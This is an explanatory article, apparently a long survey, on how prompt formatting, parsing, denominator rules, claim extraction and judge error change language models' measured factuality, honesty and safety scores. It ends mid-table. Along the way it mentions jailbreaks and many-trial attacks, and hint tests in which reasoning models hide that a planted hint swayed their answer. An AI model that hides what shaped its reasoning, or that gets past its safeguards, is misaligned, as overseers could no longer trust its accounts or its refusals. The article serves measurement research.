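# How claim extraction, segmentation, prompt formatting and parsing shape the measured honesty, factuality and safety of language models

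## The steps between a model and its score

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. To evaluate one, researchers run it on a fixed set of test items, called a benchmark, and convert its replies into a score. Some benchmarks test knowledge or skill, while others test whether a model gets its facts right, whether it is honest about what it knows and how it reached an answer, or whether it refuses to help with harmful requests. Developers and buyers use the scores to rank models and decide which to deploy, and they mostly treat a score as a property of the model.

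To score a model, a script writes each test item into a prompt, collects the model's reply, searches the reply for something it can mark, marks it, and averages the marks. This process, from test set and model to score, is the evaluation pipeline. Any step before the final verdict and average is an upstream step, even if it runs after the model has answered. Changing an upstream step can change the score even when the model stays the same.

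### One question, start to finish

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One question they reprint asks in which incident attackers used a "rogue master" to take control of emergency systems. The dataset stores the question, four options and the correct answer, B, which is the 2017 Dallas siren incident.

A script first turns that record into the exact string of characters that the model will receive. This step is called prompt serialization, and it covers the wording, the line breaks, the layout of the options and the instruction about how to answer. For a model trained on conversations, the script usually adds a chat template, the markers that identify which parts of the input are system, user or assistant text. The model then generates a response. In this example, Primus-Merged, a small model specialized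 in cybersecurity, copied out the list of options and began to explain what sort of knowledge the question required, rather than replying with a letter.

The parser, the rule or model that extracts an answer from free text, runs next. The benchmark's makers had not published one, so the auditors supplied a reconstruction that took the first option letter in the reply. Here, that was the A at the start of the copied list. The correct answer was B, so the item scored zero, which was averaged with the scores for the task's other 1,071 questions. The zero doesn't show whether Primus-Merged knew about the Dallas sirens.

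If the reply had contained no letter, the parser would have found no valid answer, which is called a parse failure. The denominator rule determines whether parse failures count as wrong or are left out of the total. When many replies cannot be parsed, the choice of rule can change a score by nearly the full range of the scale.

### The pipeline as a formula

Berriche and colleagues write the chain as a set of nested functions:

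S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, meaning the questions, the correct answers and the form in which the benchmark stores them. P is the prompt specification, which turns each record into input for the model. I is inference, which runs the model, m, on the prompts and returns text. It includes the sampling settings, the limit on reply length and any stop sequence (a string that ends generation when it appears). E is extraction and scoring, which turns the text into marks. A is aggregation, which turns the marks into the reported score, S.

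The audit breaks the four functions into nine settings:

- for P, the prompt template and the chat formatting;
- for I, the sampling method, the maximum length and the stop sequences;
- for E, the extraction rule, the scoring rule and the denominator rule;
- for A, the aggregation rule.

The model appears once, as one of two inputs to I. Everything else in the expression is the evaluator's doing.

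For a multiple-choice question E is short: find a letter, compare it with the stored one. A biography or a medical explanation has no letter to find, and E becomes a chain of its own. With y for the model's text, one can write it as E(y) = J(X(G(y))). G is segmentation, which cuts the text into units such as sentences. X is claim extraction, also called decomposition, which turns those units into a list of short statements that a checker can take one at a time. Many systems add decontextualization, the rewriting of a claim so that it makes sense alone. Nobody can check "he moved there in 1910" without knowing who moved and where. J is the judge, a language model or classifier that labels another model's output, here by comparing each claim with some body of evidence. (In some studies people do the judging.)

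Evaluators score individual claims rather than whole sentences because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The choice of unit therefore affects the score. In the paper's example, two short texts score 66.7% and 10.0% when counted claim by claim, but both score zero under a strict rule that passes a text only if everything in it is supported.

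Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, so segmentation also has to separate that reasoning from the final answer. Accuracy should be scored on the answer alone, because otherwise the pipeline can mistake an answer letter the model considered and rejected for its choice. The reasoning is still needed for tests of whether it is candid.

### What each score counts

Research on honesty, factuality and safety often uses three kinds of score. All are fractions, but they differ considerably in how they count cases where a model declines to answer.

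| Score | Counted | Divided by | A refusal or "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Claims that the evidence supports | All claims extracted from the reply | Leaves the calculation |
| Honesty: TruthfulQA, written answers | Replies judged true | All questions | Counts as true |
| Honesty: hint acknowledgement rate | Cases where the reasoning admits the hint | Cases where the hint changed the answer | Leaves the calculation |
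| Attack success rate | Adversarial prompts whose responses the judge labels harmful | All adversarial prompts tried | Counts as a failed attack |

Factual precision is the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues asked models for short biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and filtered out the replies that declined. Annotators then broke each remaining biography into "atomic facts", starting from a draft list by the model InstructGPT, and a second group labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. For one reply y the score is

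f(y) = supported claims in y ÷ all claims in y

and the model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. So there are two denominators, one made of claims and one made of replies. The published figures also show where irrelevant claims went. For ChatGPT the labels break down as 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with 14.2% for abstentions. The reported score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, which means that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator and counted against the model.

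*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, condenses it into two steps, atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation, and defines the score as supported facts divided by all facts generated. Read literally, this definition pools the claims from every reply, so a long biography counts more than a short one, whereas the 2023 formula gives each biography equal weight.

The second kind covers honesty, though its measures have little in common beyond the label. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. In the main task the model writes an answer, a person judges whether it is true, and the score is the percentage judged true. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question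 would score 100% for truth. Lin and colleagues point this out, and therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions and answers both true and informative to 21%.

The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA is scored with a different fraction. Without having the model write anything, a script computes the probability the model assigns to each stored true and false answer. The score for a question is the true answers' share of the total probability. Other evaluators show the model the options and count how often it picks correctly. "TruthfulQA accuracy" in a results table may refer to any of these scores.

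The hint acknowledgement rate concerns candour about reasoning. Anthropic, which ran the test on reasoning models in 2025, compared it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then seeing whether the student owns up. The evaluator puts a question to the model twice, once plain and once with a planted hint. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the case enters the denominator. If the written reasoning also admits the hint, it enters the numerator. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gives the formula as

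rate = influenced cases labelled as admitting the hint ÷ all influenced cases

where "influenced" means that the answer changed to match the hint. Young put 498 questions with five kinds of hint to 12 models, which makes nearly 30,000 hinted runs, and 10,276 of them qualified. The pipeline thus acts on this rate twice. A parser has to read both answers before anyone knows that they differ, and a detector then has to read the reasoning.

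The usual safety score is the attack success rate. Researchers send a model adversarial prompts, often harmful requests disguised or padded to get past its training (jailbreaks), and report the share of prompts whose responses the judge labels harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function J that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The rate then depends on how the evaluator aggregates these labels. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "single-trial" attacks, which test one finished prompt once, from "many-trial" attacks, which keep trying until something works or the budget runs out. Studies of both kinds report an "attack success rate", but a many-trial attack needs only one success among hundreds of attempts, and every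 extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mislabel a harmless reply.

### Faults that raise no error

A broken step usually raises no error, because each function in the chain returns something for almost any input, and the next function accepts that output.

CyberMetric, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues examined, ends its prompt with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the letter of the chosen answer. Gemma-4 printed "ANSWER: X" over and over without replacing the X. The parsing and scoring code worked as intended. The parser found no letter from A to D and returned the programming value None, which did not match the correct letter, so the scorer recorded a wrong answer.

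SecEval's script limited replies to five tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The script stored the error messages as the model's answers, and the parser treated stray capital letters in them as answer choices. Some of these letters happened to be correct, so the benchmark reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

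A misleading score is more dangerous when it falls in the ordinary range, because a score of 0.3% for a strong model looks odd and somebody may investigate. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran three parsers over the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The loosest parser, which sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working, gave an accuracy of 54.59%, while another gave 90.37%. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would have thought the model was mediocre.

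In safety tests, a misplaced whitespace token can make a model look safer than it is. Some attacks search for a prompt that forces the model to begin its reply with a set phrase. The model's input format requires whitespace tokens at particular positions, and if the attacker's code misplaces one, the search becomes harder and the attack weaker. Software often strips these tokens when it converts the output to readable text, so the error can be invisible even to someone who reads the transcripts. Beyer and colleagues warn that discrepancies of this sort alter results "without raising obvious errors".

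### Re-scoring and re-generation

Re-scoring is one of two main designs for measuring how much one step matters. It keeps the model's outputs fixed and changes only the processing. In Verma's comparison, three parsers processed identical outputs, so the parsers alone account for the gap of 35.78 percentage points. Anyone with the stored outputs and the settings will get the same number. But re-scoring can't measure the effect of prompts or chat templates, because a different prompt would have produced different text. It also can't determine which parser is right, because that requires someone to read the answers.

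A re-generation study changes the input or the generation settings and collects new outputs. Verma varied the limit on reply length while keeping the model weights, problems, prompts and parser the same. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Every reply hit the eight-token limit, which explains the low score.

It is often unclear why a new prompt changes a score. The prompt may change the answer the model reaches, or only the answer's format and so whether the parser can read it, and the score difference combines these effects. When Berriche and colleagues changed the sampling settings for Primus-Merged on CyberMetric, its score rose by 40 points, and they attribute most of the gain to replies in the required format and little to knowledge. Storing the outputs from both runs helps separate these effects, because a more tolerant parser can then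 read both sets. If the gap closes, the new settings mainly affected format. Exact repetition is also harder because a company can alter a hosted model without changing its name, so a second run with the same settings may not produce the same text.

Some comparisons fit neither design. For example, the two forms of TruthfulQA, likelihood scoring and written answers, share no output to re-score. Berriche and colleagues classify such cases as paired evaluation, in which the same questions go through two different interfaces.

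### Reliability and validity

Both designs test reliability, which is whether a number remains stable when the processing changes in ways that should not matter. Validity is whether the number measures the property it is named after. Berriche and colleagues audit only reliability, which they say is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a measure that is reliable but not valid. If an evaluator defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", the definition is precise and every parser will agree on it, but it has nothing to do with safety.

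Sources use "reliability" differently, which can cause confusion. Chouldechova and colleagues use it only for sampling variation, the change in scores from testing on one batch of prompts rather than another, and place systematic mismeasurement under validity. By their definition, a parser that always misreads one model's format is a validity problem, while the audit counts it as a reliability problem, which shows up when someone swaps the parser. Confidence intervals won't catch the misreading because it recurs in every sample.

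Honesty scores have the most trouble with validity. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measure accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) rather than honesty (whether it states what it believes). On their own benchmark, which separates the two, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any written account of a model's computation has to leave things out. On questions that take several linked steps, many of the explanations that the hint test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models.

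When two detectors disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one is wrong or they measure different things. One of the detectors that Young tested looks for phrases that mention the hint, such as "the professor suggested". Another uses a language model to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If a model mentions a hint in passing and then gives other reasons for choosing the hinted option, the first detector will count the response and the second may not. If both are meant to capture one thing, at least one of them is wrong. Young instead interprets the disagreement as reflecting two related constructs, mention and dependence, under a single name. Re-scoring can show how much the detectors disagree, but not which construct a "faithfulness" score should report, because that depends on how faithfulness is defined.

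## What arithmetic alone shows about missing outputs, claim counts and judge errors

An evaluator can calculate several of these effects before running any model. Each score is a fraction, so simple algebra shows how much a rule change moves it. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Answers the parser could not read

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 questions. The parser finds an answer in 900 of model A's replies, and 720 of those answers are right. It finds an answer in every one of model B's replies, and 760 are right. Model A leads by 80% to 76% if the evaluator drops parse failures, but trails by 72% to 76% if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

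With c right answers, v parsed replies and n questions, dropping failures gives c/v and counting them as wrong gives c/n. The parse rate, v/n, links the two:

c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

A model that leads on c/v therefore falls behind on c/n if its rival's parse rate is higher by a larger factor. A's accuracy on parsed answers is 1.05 times B's, but B's parse rate is 1.11 times A's, so B leads on c/n. The same reversal occurred with real models in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026). On one task, Emotion-LLaMA led AffectGPT by 5.22 to 4.64 when unparsable outputs scored zero, but AffectGPT led by 27.38 to 8.61 when only parsable outputs counted. Only 17% of AffectGPT's outputs were parsable. Berriche and colleagues found a reported accuracy of 100% that was based on two parsed answers out of 1,000.

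Each rule assigns a value to answers that nobody has read. If q is the share of A's 100 unparsed replies that were right, A's true accuracy is (72 + 10q)%.

| Treatment of A's 100 failures | A | B | Assumed number right among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 76% | 80 |
| Count them as wrong | 72% | 76% | 0 |
| Assume nothing | 72% to 82% | 76% | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |

The models tie if 40 of the 100 were right. The ranking depends on whether the real number is above or below 40, and neither rule provides evidence about that.

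The last row of the table uses a method from economics. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits a population into people whose outcomes a researcher observed and people whose outcomes are missing. The data reveal the average for the observed group and the size of both groups, but say nothing about the average for the missing group. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, that average does too. For a test with m = n − v parse failures, this gives

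c/n ≤ true accuracy ≤ (c + m)/n

The range of possible average scores has width m/n, the share of replies that failed to parse. A longer test doesn't narrow it, because failures grow in proportion to the number of questions. This assumes only that each reply's correct score is between 0 and 1.

For two models on the same n questions, A is certain to be ahead only if

c(A) > c(B) + m(B)

The leading model is certain to be ahead only if its lead in right answers exceeds the other model's number of parse failures. B has 40 more right answers than A, but A has 100 parse failures, so A could be anywhere from 4 points behind B to 6 points ahead. B would need more than 820 right answers for its lead to be certain.

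Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, later dismissed it because the ranges were too wide to be useful, which is the usual complaint. Manski replies that an honest range is more useful than a precise figure based on an assumption nobody believes, and that researchers have many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single figure. For instance, an evaluator might accept that unparsed replies are right no more often than parsed ones. A's range then shrinks to between 72% and 80%, which still includes B's 76%. Language model evaluators, unlike most survey researchers, can also often read the missing answers, because a reply that was not empty or cut short is probably still on disk.

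The ranges can be narrow enough to settle most comparisons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests ways of describing 430 people to models that must predict their answers, and its sensitivity analysis lets the error on every missing prediction take any value from 0 to 1. Of 270 comparisons, 256 kept their direction whatever those errors were. Worst-case bounds cover only missing outputs, and when the analysis also allowed for sampling error in who took part, only 102 comparisons kept their direction.

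### Which rule to choose

The choice of rule depends partly on what the score is for. *LDU-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize defects in chip manufacturing, counts invalid outputs as wrong because a model that can't follow the output format is less useful in a review pipeline. For that purpose, c/n is the right quantity because it measures how often the model delivers a usable correct answer, and no data are missing. For an evaluator who wants to measure what the model knows, the invalid outputs are missing data, so c/n isn't necessarily the right quantity.

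*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) instead drops unparsable responses, on the ground that inspection traced the failures to the models rather than the parser. Nearly half of these responses contained several contradictory answers, and about a fifth were pathological outputs such as endless repetition. This looks like a better argument for marking them wrong, since a model that gives contradictory answers has failed to answer the question. With a failure rate of 1.3%, the choice can move the overall score by at most 1.3 points.

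A further rule scores every model only on the questions that all of them answered. This removes the worry that one model skipped hard questions that another attempted, but it makes each model's score depend on which questions the other models answered. For models A and B, the rule keeps only the 900 questions on which A's answer parsed. A scores 80%. B's score depends on how many of the 100 discarded questions it had answered correctly. If it had answered 70 correctly, it scores 76.7%, and if 20, it scores 82.2%, which is higher than A's score.

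*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, applied this rule to 17 models as a check, which left 187 of 222 questions. The change was small: Fable gained 1.2 points, to reach 73.5%, while Gemini lost one point and ended at 63.4%. The first eight places stayed the same. The paper points out that under this rule a model loses credit for a good answer whenever any other model left the question blank.

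### Missing verdicts in a safety test

In a safety test the judge's output also needs parsing, so a verdict can be missing even when the model's response is readable. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 attacks and gets 150 readable verdicts, 30 of them "harmful". The attack success rate is 20% if the evaluator drops the other 50 (30/150), 15% if it counts them as harmless (30/200), and 40% if it counts them as harmful (80/200). The last two figures are the worst-case bounds, and the gap between them again equals the share of missing verdicts, 25%.

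A script that turns every missing value into 0 can make a model look worse on a knowledge test, where 0 means wrong, and better on a safety test, where 0 means no harm.

Random failures are a fairly minor problem. If every verdict is equally likely to go missing, regardless of the attack, model or response, the 150 readable verdicts are a fair sample of the 200, and the 20% figure is right apart from sampling error. Counting missing verdicts as harmless would understate the rate by the same factor for every model, so the ranking would not change.

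Suppose that half of the 200 attacks were plain requests and half were written in a code. The judge returned a readable verdict for all 100 plain requests and marked 10 responses harmful. It returned a readable verdict for only 50 of the coded requests and marked 20 responses harmful. The overall rate is still 30 out of 150, or 20%. But coded attacks had a 40% success rate among the readable verdicts, and they make up a third of those verdicts instead of half. Giving the two types equal weight, as the evaluator intended, raises the overall rate to 25%.

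This failure also makes comparisons between models misleading. A second model with the same weaknesses, 10% on plain requests and 40% on coded ones, would score 25% and look less safe if the judge could score all its responses. Averaging the rates for each attack type separately removes that error if the judge's failures are random within each type. If the judge fails mainly on coded responses that comply with the request, 40% is too low, and the true rate for coded attacks could be as high as 70%.

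Parse failures in practice are far from random. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a pattern-matching parser failed on 97.6% of answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM and on none from the 9-billion version. For the 8-billion version of Llama-3, the parser failed on 0.1% of answers to ARC-Challenge and 25.2% of answers to GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. If failures are also more common on the harder questions within a test, which seems likely, dropping the unparsed answers makes a model look better than it is.

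Judges' verdicts show the same pattern. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about medicines in two modes. The judges' verdicts were unparsable for 47% to 50% of answers in "graph" mode, which produces prose with many claims, and for 30% to 35% in "linear" mode. The main results exclude the unparsable verdicts. Counting them as "No" lowered graph mode's score more than linear mode's and reversed their ranking, although the strongest baseline model stayed the same.

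Missing outputs can shift a measured rate by at most their share of all outputs, and the actual shift may be much smaller. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, the smallest of which gave unparsable output 23% of the time. Counting the failures as positive, counting them as negative or excluding them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 for five of the seven.

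### How finely a text is cut

The evaluator's method of extracting claims determines the denominator of factual precision. Suppose a model writes one true sentence and one false sentence. If the claim extractor treats each as a single claim, precision is 1/2, or 50%. If it splits the true sentence into four true claims and leaves the false one whole, precision is 4/5, or 80%. If it splits only the false sentence, into four false claims, precision is 1/5, or 20%.

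In general, a text with a supported and b unsupported claims scores a/(a + b). Splitting every claim into k parts leaves this unchanged, because k cancels. The score moves only when the extractor cuts supported and unsupported material differently. The formula treats every claim as one unit of equal weight, whether it gives someone's cause of death or notes that the person was a person. (Splitting can also change the labels, since a false sentence often contains a true part.)

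Repeating a claim affects the score much as splitting it does, because a true claim listed three times counts three times. For this reason, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) filtered out redundant claims before computing FActScore in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

The next choice is how to combine responses. Suppose one response contains 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and another contains 5 claims, 1 supported. Pooling the claims gives 37/45, or 82%. Averaging the two responses' precision, 90% and 20%, gives 55%. The pooled figure is the chance that a claim drawn at random from everything the model wrote is supported. For responses with T claims and precision P, the two figures are related by

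pooled precision = average precision + covariance(T, P) ÷ average T

If longer responses are neither more nor less precise than short ones, the covariance is zero, and pooling all claims gives the same score as averaging precision over responses. If a model writes long responses about famous people and short, less accurate ones about obscure people, pooling gives it a higher score than averaging does.

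A similar choice arises when a model writes several texts on each topic, since researchers can average the scores over all texts or by topic first. The weights are often so even that this choice barely changes the result. Ramesh and colleagues report FActScore both ways, and none of the ten pairs of figures in their main comparison differs by more than 0.2 points.

A response with no claims has a precision of 0/0, so the evaluator has to choose how to score it. Suppose 8 of 10 responses contain no checkable claim and the other 2 are each 90% supported. Average precision is 90% if the empty responses are excluded and 18% if they are scored zero. As with parse failures, the second figure is the first multiplied by a rate, here the share of responses that contain claims. Pooling claims across responses excludes the empty ones automatically, because they add nothing to either the supported claims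 or the total. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding such responses raised the precision of one model with very short answers from 0.101 to 0.781. It follows that only about 13% of its responses contained a claim.

### Rewarding detail with F1@K

A model can reach high precision by saying very little. To discourage this, some benchmarks combine precision with a measure of how much the response covers. Nobody has a complete list of the true facts that a good answer would contain, so the evaluator picks a target number, K. For a response with S supported claims out of T:

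- precision is P = S/T;
- recall is R = min(1, S/K);
- F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).

As long as S is no greater than K, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

A response with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 20/30, or 0.67, at K = 10. With the same text, claims and verdicts, it scores 20/50, or 0.40, at K = 30.

Changing K can also reorder models, because K determines how much recall a short response loses. At K = 10, a short response with 10 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.91, and a long one with 20 out of 40 scores 0.67. At K = 40, the short response scores 0.38 and the long one 0.50. Once a response has K supported claims, further supported claims can't raise its recall, but each unsupported one still lowers its precision.

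The formula sets the same target of K supported claims for every prompt, which is hard to defend when one prompt asks about a head of state and another about a minor garden designer. The right K also depends on the extractor. If a finer extractor doubles every count, 10 supported claims out of 20 become 20 out of 40. Precision stays at 50%, but F1@K at K = 30 rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Evaluators sometimes set K to the median number of claims among the models they are comparing, so adding a model changes the scores of all the others. Amatya and colleagues found shifts of more than 0.1 for identical responses.

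### Judges that make mistakes

So far every verdict that exists has been correct. Real judges make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless. If p is the true rate of harm, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

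The first term represents harmful outputs that the judge correctly flags, and the second represents harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The same formula works for any yes-or-no label, such as whether evidence supports a claim or whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10,000 responses:

| | Common harm | Rare harm |
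|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 5,000 (50%) | 100 (1%) |
| Harmful and flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Observed rate | 47.5% | 5.85% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 15% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. Its two kinds of error nearly cancel when harm is common, but when harm is rare, false alarms far outnumber the real cases and the reported rate is almost six times too high. A second model that produced harm twice as often, 2% of the time, would get an observed rate of 6.7%, only slightly above the first model's 5.85%.

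Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, and they give the point where the bias changes sign:

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the judge in the table, this is 33%. For the judge in their own example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, it is 75%, so that judge would overestimate any true accuracy below 75%.

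False alarms also accumulate when an attack is attempted many times. If a judge with 95% specificity has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, a model that never produces anything harmful still has a 92% chance of at least one recorded "success" in 50 attempts. Independence is a strong assumption, since a judge that misclassifies one refusal will probably misclassify similar ones.

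### Correcting for the judge

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for screening tests:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare harm, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 gives the true 1%. The denominator measures how much better the judge is than guessing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that it must not be zero, and Lee and colleagues require it to be positive. When it is zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about p.

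To use the correction, an evaluator must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of responses and treating their labels as the truth. The sample need not contain the same share of harmful responses as the test, which Lee and colleagues stress as a practical advantage. It must be large, though, because small errors in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate when harm is rare. If the evaluator in the rare-harm example had estimated specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would have been 2.2%. At 94%, it would have been slightly below zero. Reducing the standard error of specificity to one percentage point takes about 475 labelled harmless responses. For the common harm, the same errors would change the corrected rate by less than one percentage point.

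*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The study then applied these figures to 65,704 pairs, with confidence intervals that allowed for the small size of the labelled set. The correction requires the judge's error rates to be constant across all of those pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

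That assumption is the weak point when comparing models. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. If the error rates differ, a gap can appear even when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems on which half of all attacks truly succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. Reporting only the judge's 80% accuracy would hide this difference.

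Correcting both systems with error rates measured only on the first gives corrected rates of 50% and 73%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this problem is general. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is below 1, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates, and more so when the judge is weaker. In a case study on biology questions, sharing one set of error rates between two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, the divisor was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where the judge was barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's outputs before trusting a shared correction, which uses some of the human labels that sharing would save.

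## Fixed texts scored with different claim extractors

The corrections for judge error treat the list of claims as fixed. For a long answer, an extractor produces that list, and two extractors rarely produce the same one. Several groups have measured how much the choice of extractor affects scores by re-scoring stored texts with different extractors.

### Three ways to build a list of claims

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all split a response into sentences, extract claims from each one, retrieve evidence, and pass the claims and evidence to a judge. They differ in how much surrounding text the extractor receives and in which claims count toward the denominator.

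FActScore's extractor processes one sentence at a time. Its prompt consists of a short instruction, eight worked examples and the sentence. Min and colleagues designed the metric for biographies, which consist mostly of checkable statements about one person, so it counts every claim the extractor returns. The extractor doesn't restore context that the sentence lacks. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", so the judge has to work out whose credits these are.

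SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds two steps. As Song, Kim and Iyyer explain in *VERISCORE* (2024), it reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with a brief task description, has a model rewrite each claim to replace vague references, and then has a model decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. With GPT-4, these extra steps were slow and expensive, and the relevance check also discarded claims that someone could have verified. (Song and colleagues were proposing a rival metric.)

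VeriScore uses a single prompt to extract claims, make them understandable on their own, and leave out advice, fiction and opinion. The extractor receives the target sentence between two markers, with up to three sentences before it and one after. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
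| Restoring context | No step for it | Separate rewriting step | During extraction, from neighbouring sentences |
| Claims that count | All | Those that pass a relevance check | Only verifiable events and states |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |

VeriScore's definition produces longer claims. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim with three parts, all of which need support. A finer extractor would make the founder, the year and the place separate claims. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would have 0 of 1 claims supported under VeriScore and 2 of 3 with the finer extractor.

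They don't split claims further because that can lose the connection between facts. One of their examples is the claim that a 1968 karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. An extractor can pull out the title and the reputation as separate facts, but checking both doesn't test whether the title solidified the reputation.

Longer claims are harder to confirm or refute. Human annotators compared 320 VeriScore claims with search results and found that the results supported 55% of them. Of the remaining 144 claims, the results contradicted only 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore labels both groups "unsupported", so an unsupported claim is usually one for which the search results were inconclusive.

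Song and colleagues also had three annotators compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. The annotators preferred VeriScore's claims 93% of the time, even for biographies. The setup favoured VeriScore, because the annotators were picking the list with the least unverifiable content. To save time and money, the researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which removes claims not worth checking.

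### Finding the sentences

All three metrics depend on software that finds where sentences end. This is easy in a biography but harder in the bulleted lists that chatbots often produce. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into 6,490 sentences. Many list items had no full stop, so a standard sentence splitter would have treated several items as one sentence. To avoid this, they split the answers at line breaks first, ran the splitter on each piece, and merged any fragment of fewer than five characters with the sentence after it.

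Splitting a list into sentences can also separate its items from the introduction that explains them. The item "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be advice to businesses or a report of what one company did, and only the introduction shows which. VeriScore's window includes the three preceding sentences, so from the fourth item onward the introduction may fall outside it. Metropolitansky and Larson gave every extractor the same sentences, so their comparison is fair but doesn't measure how much the splitter alone affects a score.

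### One sentence through two extractors

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, print the claims that several extractors produced from the same sentence. GPT-4 had written that the mathematician John Nash showed an early aptitude for mathematics and earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. One extractor used FActScore's prompt. Another, R-ND, used examples that Wanner and colleagues had written themselves. Each produced nine claims, shortened here:

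| | FActScore's prompt | R-ND |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aptitude for mathematics | Aptitude for mathematics |
| 2 | Aptitude from a young age | Aptitude from a young age |
| 3 | Bachelor's in mathematics | Bachelor's in mathematics |
| 4 | Master's in mathematics | Master's in mathematics |
| 5 | Both degrees in mathematics | Degrees from Carnegie |
| 6 | Both degrees, from Carnegie | Carnegie is now Carnegie Mellon |
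| 7 | Carnegie is now Carnegie Mellon | Degrees in 1948 |
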